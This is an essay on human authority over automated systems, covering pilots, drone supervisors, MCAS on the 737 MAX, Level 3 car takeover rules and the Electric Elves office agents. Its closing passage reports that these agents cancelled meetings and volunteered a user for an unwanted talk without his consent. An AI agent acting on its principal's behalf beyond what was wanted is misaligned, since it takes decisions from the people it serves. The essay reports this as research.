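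Time pressure makes informed consent harder. Olson cites a review that found that people under time pressure use less information or consider it less deeply, rely more on the sources they think most important, and tend to stick to one strategy. A hurried pilot may therefore check the new runway and skip the page of altitudes.

The 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, shows how quickly this can become dangerous. The crew had accepted an unexpected straight-in approach, which left them short of time. They meant to fly to a point called Rozo but entered "R", the computer's code for a radio beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles in the opposite direction. The aircraft began to turn back while descending among mountains. The crew took almost a minute to realise it was off course, and it hit a mountain. The computer had carried out an instruction to turn away from the destination that a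 human colleague might have questioned.

More time would not help if the plan is too complex to assess. Olson cites an experiment in which pilots often accepted risky routes from a flight-planning aid that ignored where hazardous weather was heading. He counts this as a limit on the pilot's authority, because a pilot who cannot tell whether a recommendation is sound has little basis for overruling it.

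### Following the machine's timing, but not always its plan

A supervisor who rejects or ignores more of a machine's proposals does not necessarily oversee it better. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) studied people supervising unmanned vehicles whose software kept proposing new plans. Those who ignored these prompts and made rapid changes of their own increased their workload and made the vehicles less effective.

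*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes the experiment in more detail. Each of the 31 participants supervised three drones, one of them armed, and an uncrewed boat in three ten-minute missions. They had to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. The vehicles could divide the tasks among themselves, but the participant had to approve which tasks went into the plan.

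Every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission, a green button and a sound alerted participants to an improved plan. They could open a screen comparing it with the current plan, then accept it, try out changes or keep the current one. They could also open this screen without a prompt.

Only nine of the 31 pilots consistently reviewed plans when prompted. The researchers called them "consenters", although they had agreed to the machine's timing and not necessarily to its plans. They changed about 30% of the plans. The other 22 pilots mostly ignored the prompts or followed them some of the time. The consenters performed significantly better.

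Following the prompts may not have caused all of that advantage. The researchers identified the consenters afterwards instead of assigning people to follow or ignore the prompts. The consenters had more video-game experience than average and no military experience, so they may have been better at this kind of simulation regardless of when they reviewed the plans.

The researchers then compared the consenters with one person who always followed the prompts, accepted every plan unchanged and never added a search task.

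| Outcome | Consenters compared with the fully obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and at least 20% more at every prompting rate |
| Keeping track of known targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The consenters were busy 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which earlier research found that performance can drop sharply. They seem to have improved the search without becoming overloaded.

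These figures probably overstate what an ordinary participant would add by reviewing plans, because the comparison left out the 22 people who had performed worse. The consenters could also create new search tasks at any time, and the obedient operator never did, so some of the extra targets may have come from those searches rather than from changes to the machine's proposals.

### When agreement is the right response

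The results make sense given what the people and the software each did well. The software could plan only a short distance ahead when searching, so a person could help by sending vehicles to neglected areas. Tracking known targets required rapid calculations about several moving vehicles and targets, which the software already did well. A supervisor who accepted its tracking plans but redirected its searches would have made good use of both the software's abilities and their own.

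Agreeing to review a plan is also different from agreeing to carry it out, because a prompt to review can be worth following even when the plan needs changing. Many of the drone operators did not review plans when the machine prompted them, while the airline pilots often responded to a proposal without finding what was wrong with it. A count of approvals and refusals would not distinguish these problems.

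The drone operators had an easier comparison to make. Their screen showed each plan as a shape, filled with more colour when the vehicles would search a larger area or complete more high-priority tasks. The operators could compare these shapes quickly, but the shapes would not reveal a fault that left those totals unchanged. The researchers planted no hidden faults in the plans, so the consenters' success does not show that they would have caught something like the deleted altitude limits.

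Prompts can also come too often. About 35% of participants in the original experiment reported frustration with the planner. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) therefore gave 29 people a dial to set the interval between prompts, from one second to six minutes, and let them turn the prompts off.

Participants used the dial in 62% of the missions, but the starting interval still influenced the average interval over the mission. The average was about 65 seconds when prompts began 30 seconds apart and about 102 seconds when they began 120 seconds apart. Missions that began with more frequent prompts had significantly worse results, even though participants could slow the prompts down.

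## Emergencies in which the machine acts without asking

The drone operators could take half a minute to consider a plan, but a pilot whose engine fails during takeoff may have only one or two seconds to respond. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese systems engineer, used this case to work out when a machine should act without waiting for approval.

### Go or no go

On its takeoff run, an airliner passes its takeoff decision speed, called V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. At or above V1, the pilot should take off anyway and come back for an emergency landing, because there may not be enough runway left to stop. V1 depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway.

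The rule is simple but hard to follow. The pilot has to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies stopping, and pull back the throttles. Inagaki gives one or two seconds for all of this. Elsewhere, in *ヒューマンマシンシステム* ("Human-machine systems"), Inagaki (1997) allows a few seconds, but notes that an aircraft near V1 covers about 250 feet of runway per second. A burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure, and the alert may be false. He cites an estimate that crews could have avoided 80% of rejected-takeoff accidents by continuing.

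Inagaki's model compares the expected loss when the pilot decides with the expected loss when a computer does. Expected loss is the average cost of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. Once an alert has sounded, it has two parts:

expected loss = P(engine failed, given the alert) × average loss if it failed + P(alert is false, given the alert) × average loss if it is false

The average losses depend on the aircraft's speed and on who decides. A pilot may judge the alert correctly, misjudge it or hesitate, and a late decision can cause as great a loss as a wrong one.

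A made-up example shows why reacting quickly matters. Suppose one alert in ten is false. The computer stops the aircraft at every alert below V1, while the pilot recognises all the false ones but hesitates over 5% of alerts. A needless stop counts as 1 unit of harm, and running off the end of the runway counts as 100.

Far below V1, a pilot who hesitates still has room to stop, so the pilot's mistakes cause no loss. The computer's needless stops cause an average loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 per alert, so the pilot should decide. Just below V1, a pilot who hesitates and then brakes will overrun the runway, so the pilot's average loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5 per alert, while the computer's is still 0.1. To match the computer, the pilot could hesitate over no more than one alert in 1,000.

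The result depends heavily on the harm assigned to each outcome. A needless stop close to V1 is itself dangerous, and if it counted as 20 units of harm instead of 1, the pilot could hesitate over one alert in 50 and still do as well as the computer.

Inagaki concludes that the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1. The computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate because it is unclear whether the engine has failed. Between these points, the choice depends on the circumstances. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) summarise the principle as giving control to automation when a person cannot respond effectively in the time available.

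### Could a better rule or display be enough?

A pilot can also prepare for doubt by deciding in advance what to do about it. Inagaki (2001), in *Trust and Intelligence for Human-Machine Symbiosis*, compares two policies for an alert that the pilot cannot verify in time, which are to treat it as true or to treat it as false. The better policy depends on the alert:

- If a warning says the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the pilot should believe it. A needless climb costs time and money, while ignoring a true warning can be fatal.
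- If a system warns of a collision with another aircraft, believing it is not always better, because an unnecessary manoeuvre in crowded airspace can create new conflicts.
- If an engine-failure alert sounds during takeoff, the pilot should treat it as false and continue. By the time the pilot has finished hesitating, the aircraft may have passed V1.

Airlines already follow the first and third of these policies. In the made-up example, a pilot who continued whenever in doubt would avoid the overruns that made the computer look much better. This weakens the case for automating the decision, although the pilot still has to recognise the doubt in time to apply the rule.

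Another option is to change the display. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. In an experiment reported in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found that showing "Go" or "Abort" worked better. But Inagaki reports that shifting authority between pilot and computer made decisions more accurate than better displays alone did.

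The "Go" or "Abort" display also leaves the pilot with less authority than it seems to. A pilot who obeys the word on the screen within a second makes the final decision but has little chance to judge it. The airline pilots who approved plans without noticing the deleted altitude limits were in a similar position.

### The doctrine of final human authority

Inagaki's result conflicts with a principle that Charles Billings, a NASA aviation researcher, did much to establish. As Inagaki (1998) explains in *「人間中心の自動化」は何を目指す？* ("What does human-centred automation aim for?"), Billings reasoned that humans must be in command because they bear the final responsibility for the safety of a flight. To be in command, they must be involved in decisions, have the right information and be able to monitor the automation. The automation must behave predictably and monitor the humans, and each side must be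 able to tell what the other intends.

The strongest support for the doctrine is that designers cannot foresee everything that will happen to a machine over its lifetime. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) gives this as the most obvious reason for keeping people in such systems. A computer follows its rules even when they are wrong for the situation, so someone on the spot must be able to stop it. The doctrine does not depend on humans making better decisions on average.

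Fairness also supports the doctrine, since it is hard to justify holding pilots responsible for actions they could not prevent. Giving the computer authority also adds to the pilots' work, because they have to keep watching a system that can act by itself and might fail.

Inagaki accepts much of this but thinks the argument from responsibility can harm the people it is meant to protect. If no pilot could have understood the situation and acted in time, formal authority does little except make the pilot the person to blame. He compares the pilot to a manager in a crisis whose capable staff keep bringing good proposals but wait for approval before acting. The manager approves them as fast as possible and still falls behind.

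Inagaki uses the 1995 crash near Cali as an example. After the crew had lost track of their position, they received a warning to pull up. They applied full thrust at once but forgot that they had extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft descend. Inagaki argues that the aircraft could have cleared the mountain if a computer had retracted the brakes. Pilots hardly ever have a reason to use full thrust and speed brakes together, so a computer could safely treat the combination as a mistake.

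Automatic brake retraction is easier to justify than letting a computer stop a takeoff. Retracting the brakes would have helped the pilots do what they were already trying to do, whereas a computer that stops a takeoff chooses the goal for them. A supporter of Billings could accept automatic retraction and still reject automatic stops.

The 2002 collision of two airliners over southern Germany is a harder case for the doctrine. The aircraft's collision-avoidance systems had coordinated their advice, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the crew told to climb descended. Each crew's freedom to reject the advice also put the people on the other aircraft at risk.

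### Should a car warn the driver or brake?

Sheridan, who had helped devise the ten-level scale of automation, later worked with Inagaki on the choice between a warning and an automatic action. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider a car whose driver has not reacted to sudden braking by the car in front. To help, the software must detect both the danger and the driver's failure to brake. The chances of preventing an accident are then:

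with a warning = P(detects danger) × P(detects that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds in time)

with automatic braking = P(detects danger) × P(detects that the driver is not braking)

Automatic braking has an advantage over a warning because it does not depend on the driver responding in time. Suppose the software detects 95% of dangers and 99% of failures to brake, and 70% of drivers respond to a warning in time. A warning would then prevent about 66% of accidents caused by a failure to brake, and automatic braking about 94%.

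A system that brakes without asking may brake when there is no danger. Suppose the software mistakes 1% of safe situations for dangerous ones, and one situation in 10,000 involves a real danger and a driver who has not reacted. In 10,000 situations, the car would brake needlessly about 99 times and prevent 0.28 more accidents than a warning would. That is about 350 needless stops for each extra accident prevented, and any of those stops could cause a rear-end collision.

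These figures are invented too, but they show that the comparison leaves out how rare such emergencies are and how often the software is wrong. Inagaki and Sheridan recognise that false braking is worse than a false warning, yet conclude that automatic action is "effective and indispensable" for avoiding accidents. Their equations show that it prevents more of the accidents the system is meant to prevent, but whether it is worth having depends on those two rates.

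Waiting before acting can reduce false triggers, because the software can collect more information and an attentive driver has more time to react first. But waiting makes a warning less useful, because the driver needs time to respond to it. Automatic braking can start later than a warning because it does not depend on a human reaction.

Inagaki and Sheridan also describe driving-simulator experiments in which the software made no errors about the traffic or the driver. Drivers accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked their steering when they tried to change lanes into the path of a faster car, although this system prevented more accidents than a warning did. People may be more willing to let a machine take an action they missed than to let it block one they want to take.

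A compromise for lane changes is to stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver feels resistance but can push through it. This would prevent fewer accidents than blocking the steering, because some drivers would push through despite a real hazard, but it would let drivers complete a safe lane change after a false alarm.

### A fighter that pulls itself up

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground without realising it. In Inagaki's breakdown of such airliner accidents, the ground-warning system gave no warning in 38%, and the aircraft had no such system in another 30%. In the remaining 32%, the warning came late or the crew did not respond properly. An automatic climb could have helped in some of that last group, but not where the system detected the ground too late.

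A hard turn can drain blood from a fighter pilot's brain and make the pilot lose consciousness. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning or a request for approval. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, in 2014.

The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. It keeps calculating whether a standard recovery, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up hard, would still clear the ground. When almost no margin is left, it performs the recovery. By then, a pilot who was alert and meant to avoid the ground would normally have pulled up. Waiting this long therefore avoids most needless interventions, including during fighter pilots' deliberate low flying.

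The pilot can override the recovery, and the system returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Its designers put avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot ahead of preventing collisions. A system designed this way will fail to prevent some crashes that a more aggressive one would, but pilots have less reason to turn it off.

Inagaki describes an early version of the system that moves between levels of automation. It first warns the pilot to pull up, which is level 4 because the pilot can accept or ignore the suggestion. If the pilot responds firmly, the computer does nothing more and the pilot keeps authority. If the pilot does not respond, the system moves to level 6 and flies the recovery itself, taking authority from the pilot for only a few seconds.

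By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had credited the system with saving more than ten pilots and about as many aircraft. Nobody can be certain what would have happened without it in every case, but there is little doubt that an unconscious pilot diving towards the ground would have crashed. These rescues are much stronger evidence than a simulator score.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

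In a 1998 article, Inagaki argued that machines can safely act without being told, citing an airliner system that adjusts the controls at high speed, where the aircraft's nose would otherwise tend to drop. Boeing later gave the 737 MAX a broadly similar function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. If a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. It used only one sensor on each flight, although the aircraft had two.

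In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a badly misaligned sensor, which made the MCAS software react as if the nose were dangerously high. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, the captain countered the downward push more than 20 times with switches on the control column. Each time, MCAS stopped, waited five seconds and started again because the reading was still wrong. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

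The Lion Air pilots could have stopped MCAS by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser, as another crew had done on the same aircraft the day before. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, and the false sensor reading had also set off several other warnings. The pilots had to work out the cause while MCAS kept pushing the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

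After the crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded airlines of that procedure. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced another false reading and did cut the power. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but could not turn it at the speed they were flying. The power seems to have come back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

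These pilots formally had the final authority that Billings's doctrine requires, since they could interrupt MCAS or cut its power, but neither crew had meaningful oversight. The Lion Air crew did not know what authority MCAS had, and each time they countered it they gained only a few seconds. The Ethiopian crew knew more, but cutting the power left them unable to control the stabiliser.

Before letting the MAX fly again in the United States in 2020, the FAA required changes to MCAS and pilot training on the function. The revised software compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot move the stabiliser so far that pilots are unable to counter it by pulling on the control column.

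### When the operator misses the takeover

People may miss a machine's intervention even when the screen announces it. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, describe an experiment at ISAE, a French aerospace institute, in which 13 people supervised a robot searching for targets. When the robot found one, the participant took manual control and identified the target from the robot's video.

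At that moment, the experimenters triggered a battery failure, which made the robot start driving back to base. The battery icon turned from green to orange, the mode label flashed twice as it changed from "manual" to "supervised", and another part of the screen showed "Back to base". Nine of the 13 missed all of this. Eye tracking showed that their gaze stayed on the video, and they kept trying to identify the target as the robot headed back to base.

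A person can become so absorbed in one task that they stop noticing information that should make them reconsider it. Tessier and Dehais call this attentional tunnelling. Adding another alarm may not help, because the person can miss that one too.

In a second experiment, with 11 people, the researchers replaced the video for four seconds with a message saying that the battery had failed and the robot was returning. Nine people immediately let the robot go. The other two said they had understood the message but thought they still had time to finish the identification.

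This is a large improvement, though the two results come from separate small experiments. The new message also stated the problem more clearly than the three original signs, so removing the video may not explain the whole difference. Showing the same message beside the video would have separated the two effects.

The two who carried on are important for judging oversight because they knew what the machine was doing and chose to refuse, though they may have been wrong about the battery. In the first experiment, most people resisted the robot without knowing it had taken over.

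Tessier and Dehais describe this as a conflict in which each side can take control from the other whenever it needs to, as with the Birmingham rescue robot. In a deadly example, MCAS repeatedly pushed the Lion Air plane's nose down after the captain had countered it.

### When may a machine act without asking?

The best reason for a machine to act without approval is that waiting for approval would take too long. A designer should compare the time left before harm with the time a person needs to notice a request, understand it and answer. If the person has enough time, the machine should ask. A person's being busy is not by itself a reason to skip the question, since the Army pilots handled suggestions without a noticeable increase in workload.

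Operators can still consent in advance, when they have time to think. Inagaki suggests that automation may take life-saving actions without a command if the operator has approved such actions beforehand. This standing permission is informed only if the operator knows what the machine will do and when. The pilots who flew the MAX before the first crash could not have given informed permission for a function they had not heard of.

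Informed permission is easier to give when its scope is narrow. "Pull up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground" covers one action with an obvious purpose, whereas permission to do whatever seems safest would leave the pilot guessing what the machine might do. The action also needs limits that still work when conditions change. During a 1994 test flight at Toulouse, an Airbus A330's autopilot had calculated a climb of 6,000 feet a minute with both engines running. When the crew reduced one engine to idle, the aircraft could climb at only 2,000 feet a minute, but the autopilot was in a mode with no limit on nose angle and kept raising the nose to follow the original climb. The nose reached 31.6 degrees before the captain disconnected the autopilot, too late to prevent a crash.

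The trigger must be reliable in the conditions where the machine will act, including when a sensor fails. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement, but not an error they share. False alarms also have lasting effects. Early ground-warning systems gave so many that some pilots ignored real warnings, and some airlines decided not to buy the equipment.

A reliable system can create the opposite problem, because people may stop watching for danger themselves. Inagaki's 2001 article describes an experiment with a simulated collision warning that was right 90% of the time. Drivers who relied on it responded more slowly to real warnings than those who kept watching the road. An automatic action can protect someone who has stopped watching, but only from the dangers it is designed to handle.

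If the machine acts, the person should know immediately. For such emergencies, Inagaki proposes a level 6.5, in which the computer tells the human what it is going to do and then does it. This level falls between giving the human a limited time to veto and reporting the action afterwards. The French experiment suggests the message should appear where the person is already looking. The message should name the action and the reason so that the person can decide whether to intervene.

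An override must therefore do more than interrupt the machine briefly. If a pilot deliberately counters an action, an unchanged sensor reading should not be enough to start it again. But if an unconscious F-16 pilot drifts towards the ground a second time, the system should act again, because the pilot has not refused its help. Blocking an override could be justified where one person's refusal endangers others, as in the 2002 collision, but the pilot's own safety is not a strong enough reason.

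Finally, the machine's authority should end when the emergency does. Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot after the aircraft has cleared the ground, when the pilot has time to recover. Returning control at a worse moment can create a new emergency, as when a car hands a difficult situation to a driver with only a few seconds' notice.

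## Cars that hand control back to the driver

A car that drives itself on a motorway eventually reaches something it can't handle, such as its exit or roadworks, and has to hand control back to the driver, who may be watching a film. In most of the simulator experiments, participants were already working at the controls when authority shifted, so they had less to catch up on.

Engineers call this arrangement conditional driving automation. It is Level 3 on the car industry's scale, which runs from 0 to 5 and is separate from Sheridan and Verplank's. The driver of a Level 3 car may do something else while the software drives, but must be ready to resume driving when the car issues a takeover request. In a Level 2 car, the software steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises it throughout.

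In a Level 3 car, who can shift control depends on the direction of the shift. Only the driver can start the automation, and the driver can take back control at any time. The car can prompt the driver to take over, but it must keep driving until the driver does so or the car has stopped.

### What happens after a takeover request

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how such a car must behave. It applies to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. A handoff to the driver goes like this:

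1. The car detects a limit. It may know about the limit in advance, like a motorway exit, or meet it unexpectedly, like bad weather or a load that has fallen off a truck. The car must also issue a request if it detects a fault in its own system, or if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.
2. The car warns the driver with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It immediately suspends films and other distractions on its built-in screens. Within four seconds it must make the warning more intense, and the stronger warning must include something the driver can feel.
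3. The car goes on driving while it waits. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it.
4. The driver takes over, for example by holding the wheel and steering, or by taking hold of the wheel while looking at the road.
5. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It turns on the hazard lights and brings itself to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before doing this, unless it has a severe failure, in which case it may start at once.

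A sleeping driver cannot respond to a takeover request, so the car also has to check on the driver between requests. It looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two kinds of sign in the past 30 seconds, it must give a warning. If the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. A driver who dozed off could travel for 45 seconds before the request came, which is about 1.6 kilometres at 130 km/h.

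### Half a kilometre without a driver

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 36 metres a second. The table describes a car whose driver never responds, assuming the car holds its speed for the full ten seconds and then brakes steadily at 4 metres per second squared.

| Time since the request | Distance travelled | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 m | The car issues the request |
| 4 seconds | 144 m | The car must have intensified the warning |
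| 10 seconds | 361 m | The car may begin to stop |
| 19 seconds | 524 m | The car comes to a standstill |

If the car knows about a limit in advance, the regulation requires it to ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before reaching that limit. In this example, the car would have to ask at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, the distance would be about 200 metres.

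An unexpected limit may be much closer than that. If the car first detects a fallen load 200 metres ahead, it will hit the load in under six seconds unless it brakes. The car must wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over, but this doesn't guarantee that the driver has ten seconds before a collision. The car has to brake for the load on its own, as an automatic emergency braking system would. A Level 3 car therefore has to be able to handle, for a while, the situation it is asking the driver to take over.

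That is hardest when the car itself has failed. After a severe failure, the system may no longer be able to meet all the regulation's requirements, and the regulation then requires only that it aim for a safe transfer of control to the driver.

### How quickly drivers respond, and how well

Ten seconds seems ample compared with the average takeover time in experiments. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 129 experiments on takeover times. The average was a little under three seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels about 100 metres. But the averages for individual test conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20, and by 20 seconds the car in the table would have stopped.

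Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower when they had been looking at something else or holding a device such as a phone. Because urgency speeds up responses, a short takeover time partly reflects how little time the experimenters allowed, and does not show that three seconds is enough. An average is also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, whom a fallback has to protect.

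Drivers who take back control faster can do it less well. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds acted sooner, but their reactions were generally poorer. De Winter and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment in which drivers braked later in a takeover when the automation had been fully reliable until then than when it had worked only half the time. The drivers with reliable automation may have assumed the car would deal with the problem.

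Takeover time is usually measured up to the moment the driver first grips the wheel, steers or brakes. Regaining situation awareness takes longer, because the driver has to find the other cars, work out which are getting closer and understand why the automation is handing back control. Someone who grabs the wheel after two seconds may not yet know about a motorcycle in the next lane.

The regulation partly accounts for this difference. If the driver responds to a request just by taking hold of the wheel, the car may switch off its automation only after confirming that the driver is attentive. The car can check this by detecting whether the driver is looking at the road or mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task.

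This check has two weaknesses. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at the road but not whether they understand what they see, so at best it covers the first part of situation awareness. The driver can also bypass the check, because the regulation lets them switch the system off by deliberately pressing a control. The car must then make sure that the driver has control of the steering, but it does not have to confirm where they are looking. This preserves the driver's right to take over at any time, but it also lets a startled driver take over before they are ready.

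### Should the driver ever let go?

Sheridan and Verplank distinguished trading control, in which the human and the computer do a task at different times, from sharing control, in which both work on it at once. A takeover request is part of trading control, because under shared control the driver never stops driving.

De Winter and colleagues disagree about whether cars should use shared control or traded control, in which the driver and the automation take turns driving. Abbink argues for haptic shared control, in which the automation applies a light force to the steering wheel or accelerator. The driver can follow the force or push against it without switching the system off. According to Abbink, this keeps the driver involved and lets them feel when the automation is reaching its limits. Traded control works in airliners because pilots have extensive training, strict procedures and usually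 more time, all of which most drivers lack.

Abbink's most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator test by Flemisch and colleagues, in which a sensor failed just before a curve. The drivers with shared control stayed in their lane, and all those with traded control left the road. But the automation failed silently, so these drivers never received a takeover request. The test shows the danger of relying on a driver to notice a failure unprompted, as a Level 2 car does. It is less relevant to a Level 3 car that detects the failure and keeps driving for ten seconds.

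De Winter replies that such failures are rare and that shared control helps little the rest of the time. In one simulator study, drivers using it stayed closer to the centre of a narrow lane, at an average distance of 7.4 centimetres instead of 8.7, but they also drove faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106. The driver and the automation may also push against each other when one starts to change lanes and the other keeps to the current lane. When the driver steers the same way the automation would, the forces are too faint to feel, so the driver may not know whether the system is on.

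De Winter also uses results from an experiment on emergency swerves around a pedestrian. If the automation steered correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%, the expected number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies would be:

- 10 if the automation had sole control of the steering
- 55 if it shared control and pushed the wheel hard
- 228 if it shared control and pushed gently

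Sharing control caused more collisions because the driver had to steer with the automation even when it was correct. The ranking depends on the assumption that the automation steers the wrong way in 1% of emergencies. On these figures, that rate would have to exceed about 5% before shared control with a strong push could do better.

The two positions overlap, because Abbink accepts traded control once a car is reliable enough for its maker to take responsibility while the automation is on. He objects to cars that do the driving while the driver remains responsible for everything that goes wrong. Both sides agree that traded control does better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones.

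### Carmakers retreat to Level 2

Carmakers are also retreating from Level 3 systems, for which the manufacturer is liable while the system is driving. S&P Global (2026) reported in April that BMW and Mercedes-Benz still offered Level 3 systems, with very limited availability, but were giving them up. Stellantis had shelved its own in 2025. The reasons included high costs, weak demand and slow regulation, since each country has to change its own law before anyone can use these systems on its roads.

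BMW charged €6,000 for a system that worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. Mercedes's system reached 95 km/h in Germany at the end of 2024, but in the United States it stayed at 40 mph (64 km/h) and worked only in California and Nevada. Both systems stayed well below the 130 km/h that the regulation permits, so the half-kilometre handoff in the table describes what the rules allow more than what these drivers experienced.

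The revised BMW 7 Series, which went into production in July 2026, and the revised Mercedes S-Class both come without Level 3. Mercedes now offers a more capable Level 2 system that handles city streets as well as motorways. It planned to open this system to some Californian drivers in December. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes still intends to build a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

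Other companies are mostly still testing or planning Level 3 cars. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that a pilot fleet of one of them, made by the carmaker BAIC, had covered more than 150,000 kilometres by mid-October 2026, partly on set routes such as an airport expressway. Volkswagen received a test permit in China in October. It and the Chinese company Changan are aiming for Level 3 in 2027. General Motors plans to introduce an eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ.

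For now, drivers are more likely to encounter the arrangement that Abbink objects to. BMW's newer Level 2 system lets them take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but they remain fully responsible, have to notice the car's mistakes themselves, and can't count on a takeover request with ten seconds to respond.

The same system does have a good way of getting consent. When it can change lanes, the driver approves the change by looking in the side mirror. Unlike pressing a button, this makes the driver look where a danger would be. However, the car might register an ordinary glance as approval.

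### When the driver has accepted the task

A car could use more of the ten seconds to prepare the driver. If the alert were "left lane closed ahead, merge right" instead of "take over", the driver would also know what to look for. Slowing down helps too, because at 80 km/h the car covers 222 metres in ten seconds instead of 361, which gives the driver longer to look around before reaching the roadworks.

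The driver also needs to know that the car has stopped driving. The regulation forbids a Level 3 system from dropping automatically into a lesser form of automation, such as ordinary lane-keeping, when the driver switches it off. Without this rule, a driver might feel the wheel move and believe that the car was still driving. But the car may reduce its steering support gradually, so that the driver doesn't have to take over all the steering at once.

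Drivers should also learn their role before the first request to take over. When a UN forum adopted broader rules for automated driving in June 2026, the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, called for the role of the "fallback user" to be clear and consistent between countries. It pointed out that even if a car can drive itself, an ordinary driver may not know how to operate it safely.

Some drivers will still not respond, because they have fallen ill or are too deeply asleep. An office program can postpone a meeting if its user doesn't reply, but a moving car has to stop somewhere. Stopping in a fast lane could cause the collision that the manoeuvre is meant to prevent. The regulation therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes by itself during the manoeuvre, so that it can try to reach the hard shoulder. If it can't get there safely, it stops in its lane with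 the hazard lights on, and the drivers behind have to avoid it.

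## Electric Elves: office agents that chose when to ask

In June 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute began using office software called Electric Elves in its own work. When a user didn't reply, the software chose whether to keep waiting, postpone the matter, ask someone else or make the decision itself.

Each member had a software agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday tracked its user through their calendar, their computer activity and a GPS receiver attached to a handheld computer. If the user was running late for a meeting, Friday could warn the other members' agents, postpone the meeting or cancel it. It could also volunteer its user to give a talk, or order lunch. USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001) describes a day when the group's leader, Milind Tambe, got stuck in traffic.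 His agent detected the delay from the GPS signal and arranged to postpone his next meeting without any action from him.

GPS could show that Tambe was late, but not whether he would rather postpone the meeting or let it go ahead without him. So for each decision, Friday had to choose between asking its user and acting alone. This gave Friday the invocation authority, because it determined when the user got to decide. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes two designs for making that choice.

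### Two decision trees and four mistakes

The first design learned from examples. When a decision came up, Friday recorded roughly a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into two decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions. One tree predicted what the user would choose, and the other predicted whether the user would want to be asked.

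Early tests went well, but when the second tree called for asking the user, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues sat in the meeting room while it waited for someone who was away from their screen. The researchers added a time limit, so that after five minutes without a reply Friday followed the first tree. They then ran the system around the clock, and it made some serious mistakes:

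- Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too broadly from its examples.
- David Pynadath's agent cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One agent postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give, after the time limit expired and it followed a bad rule.

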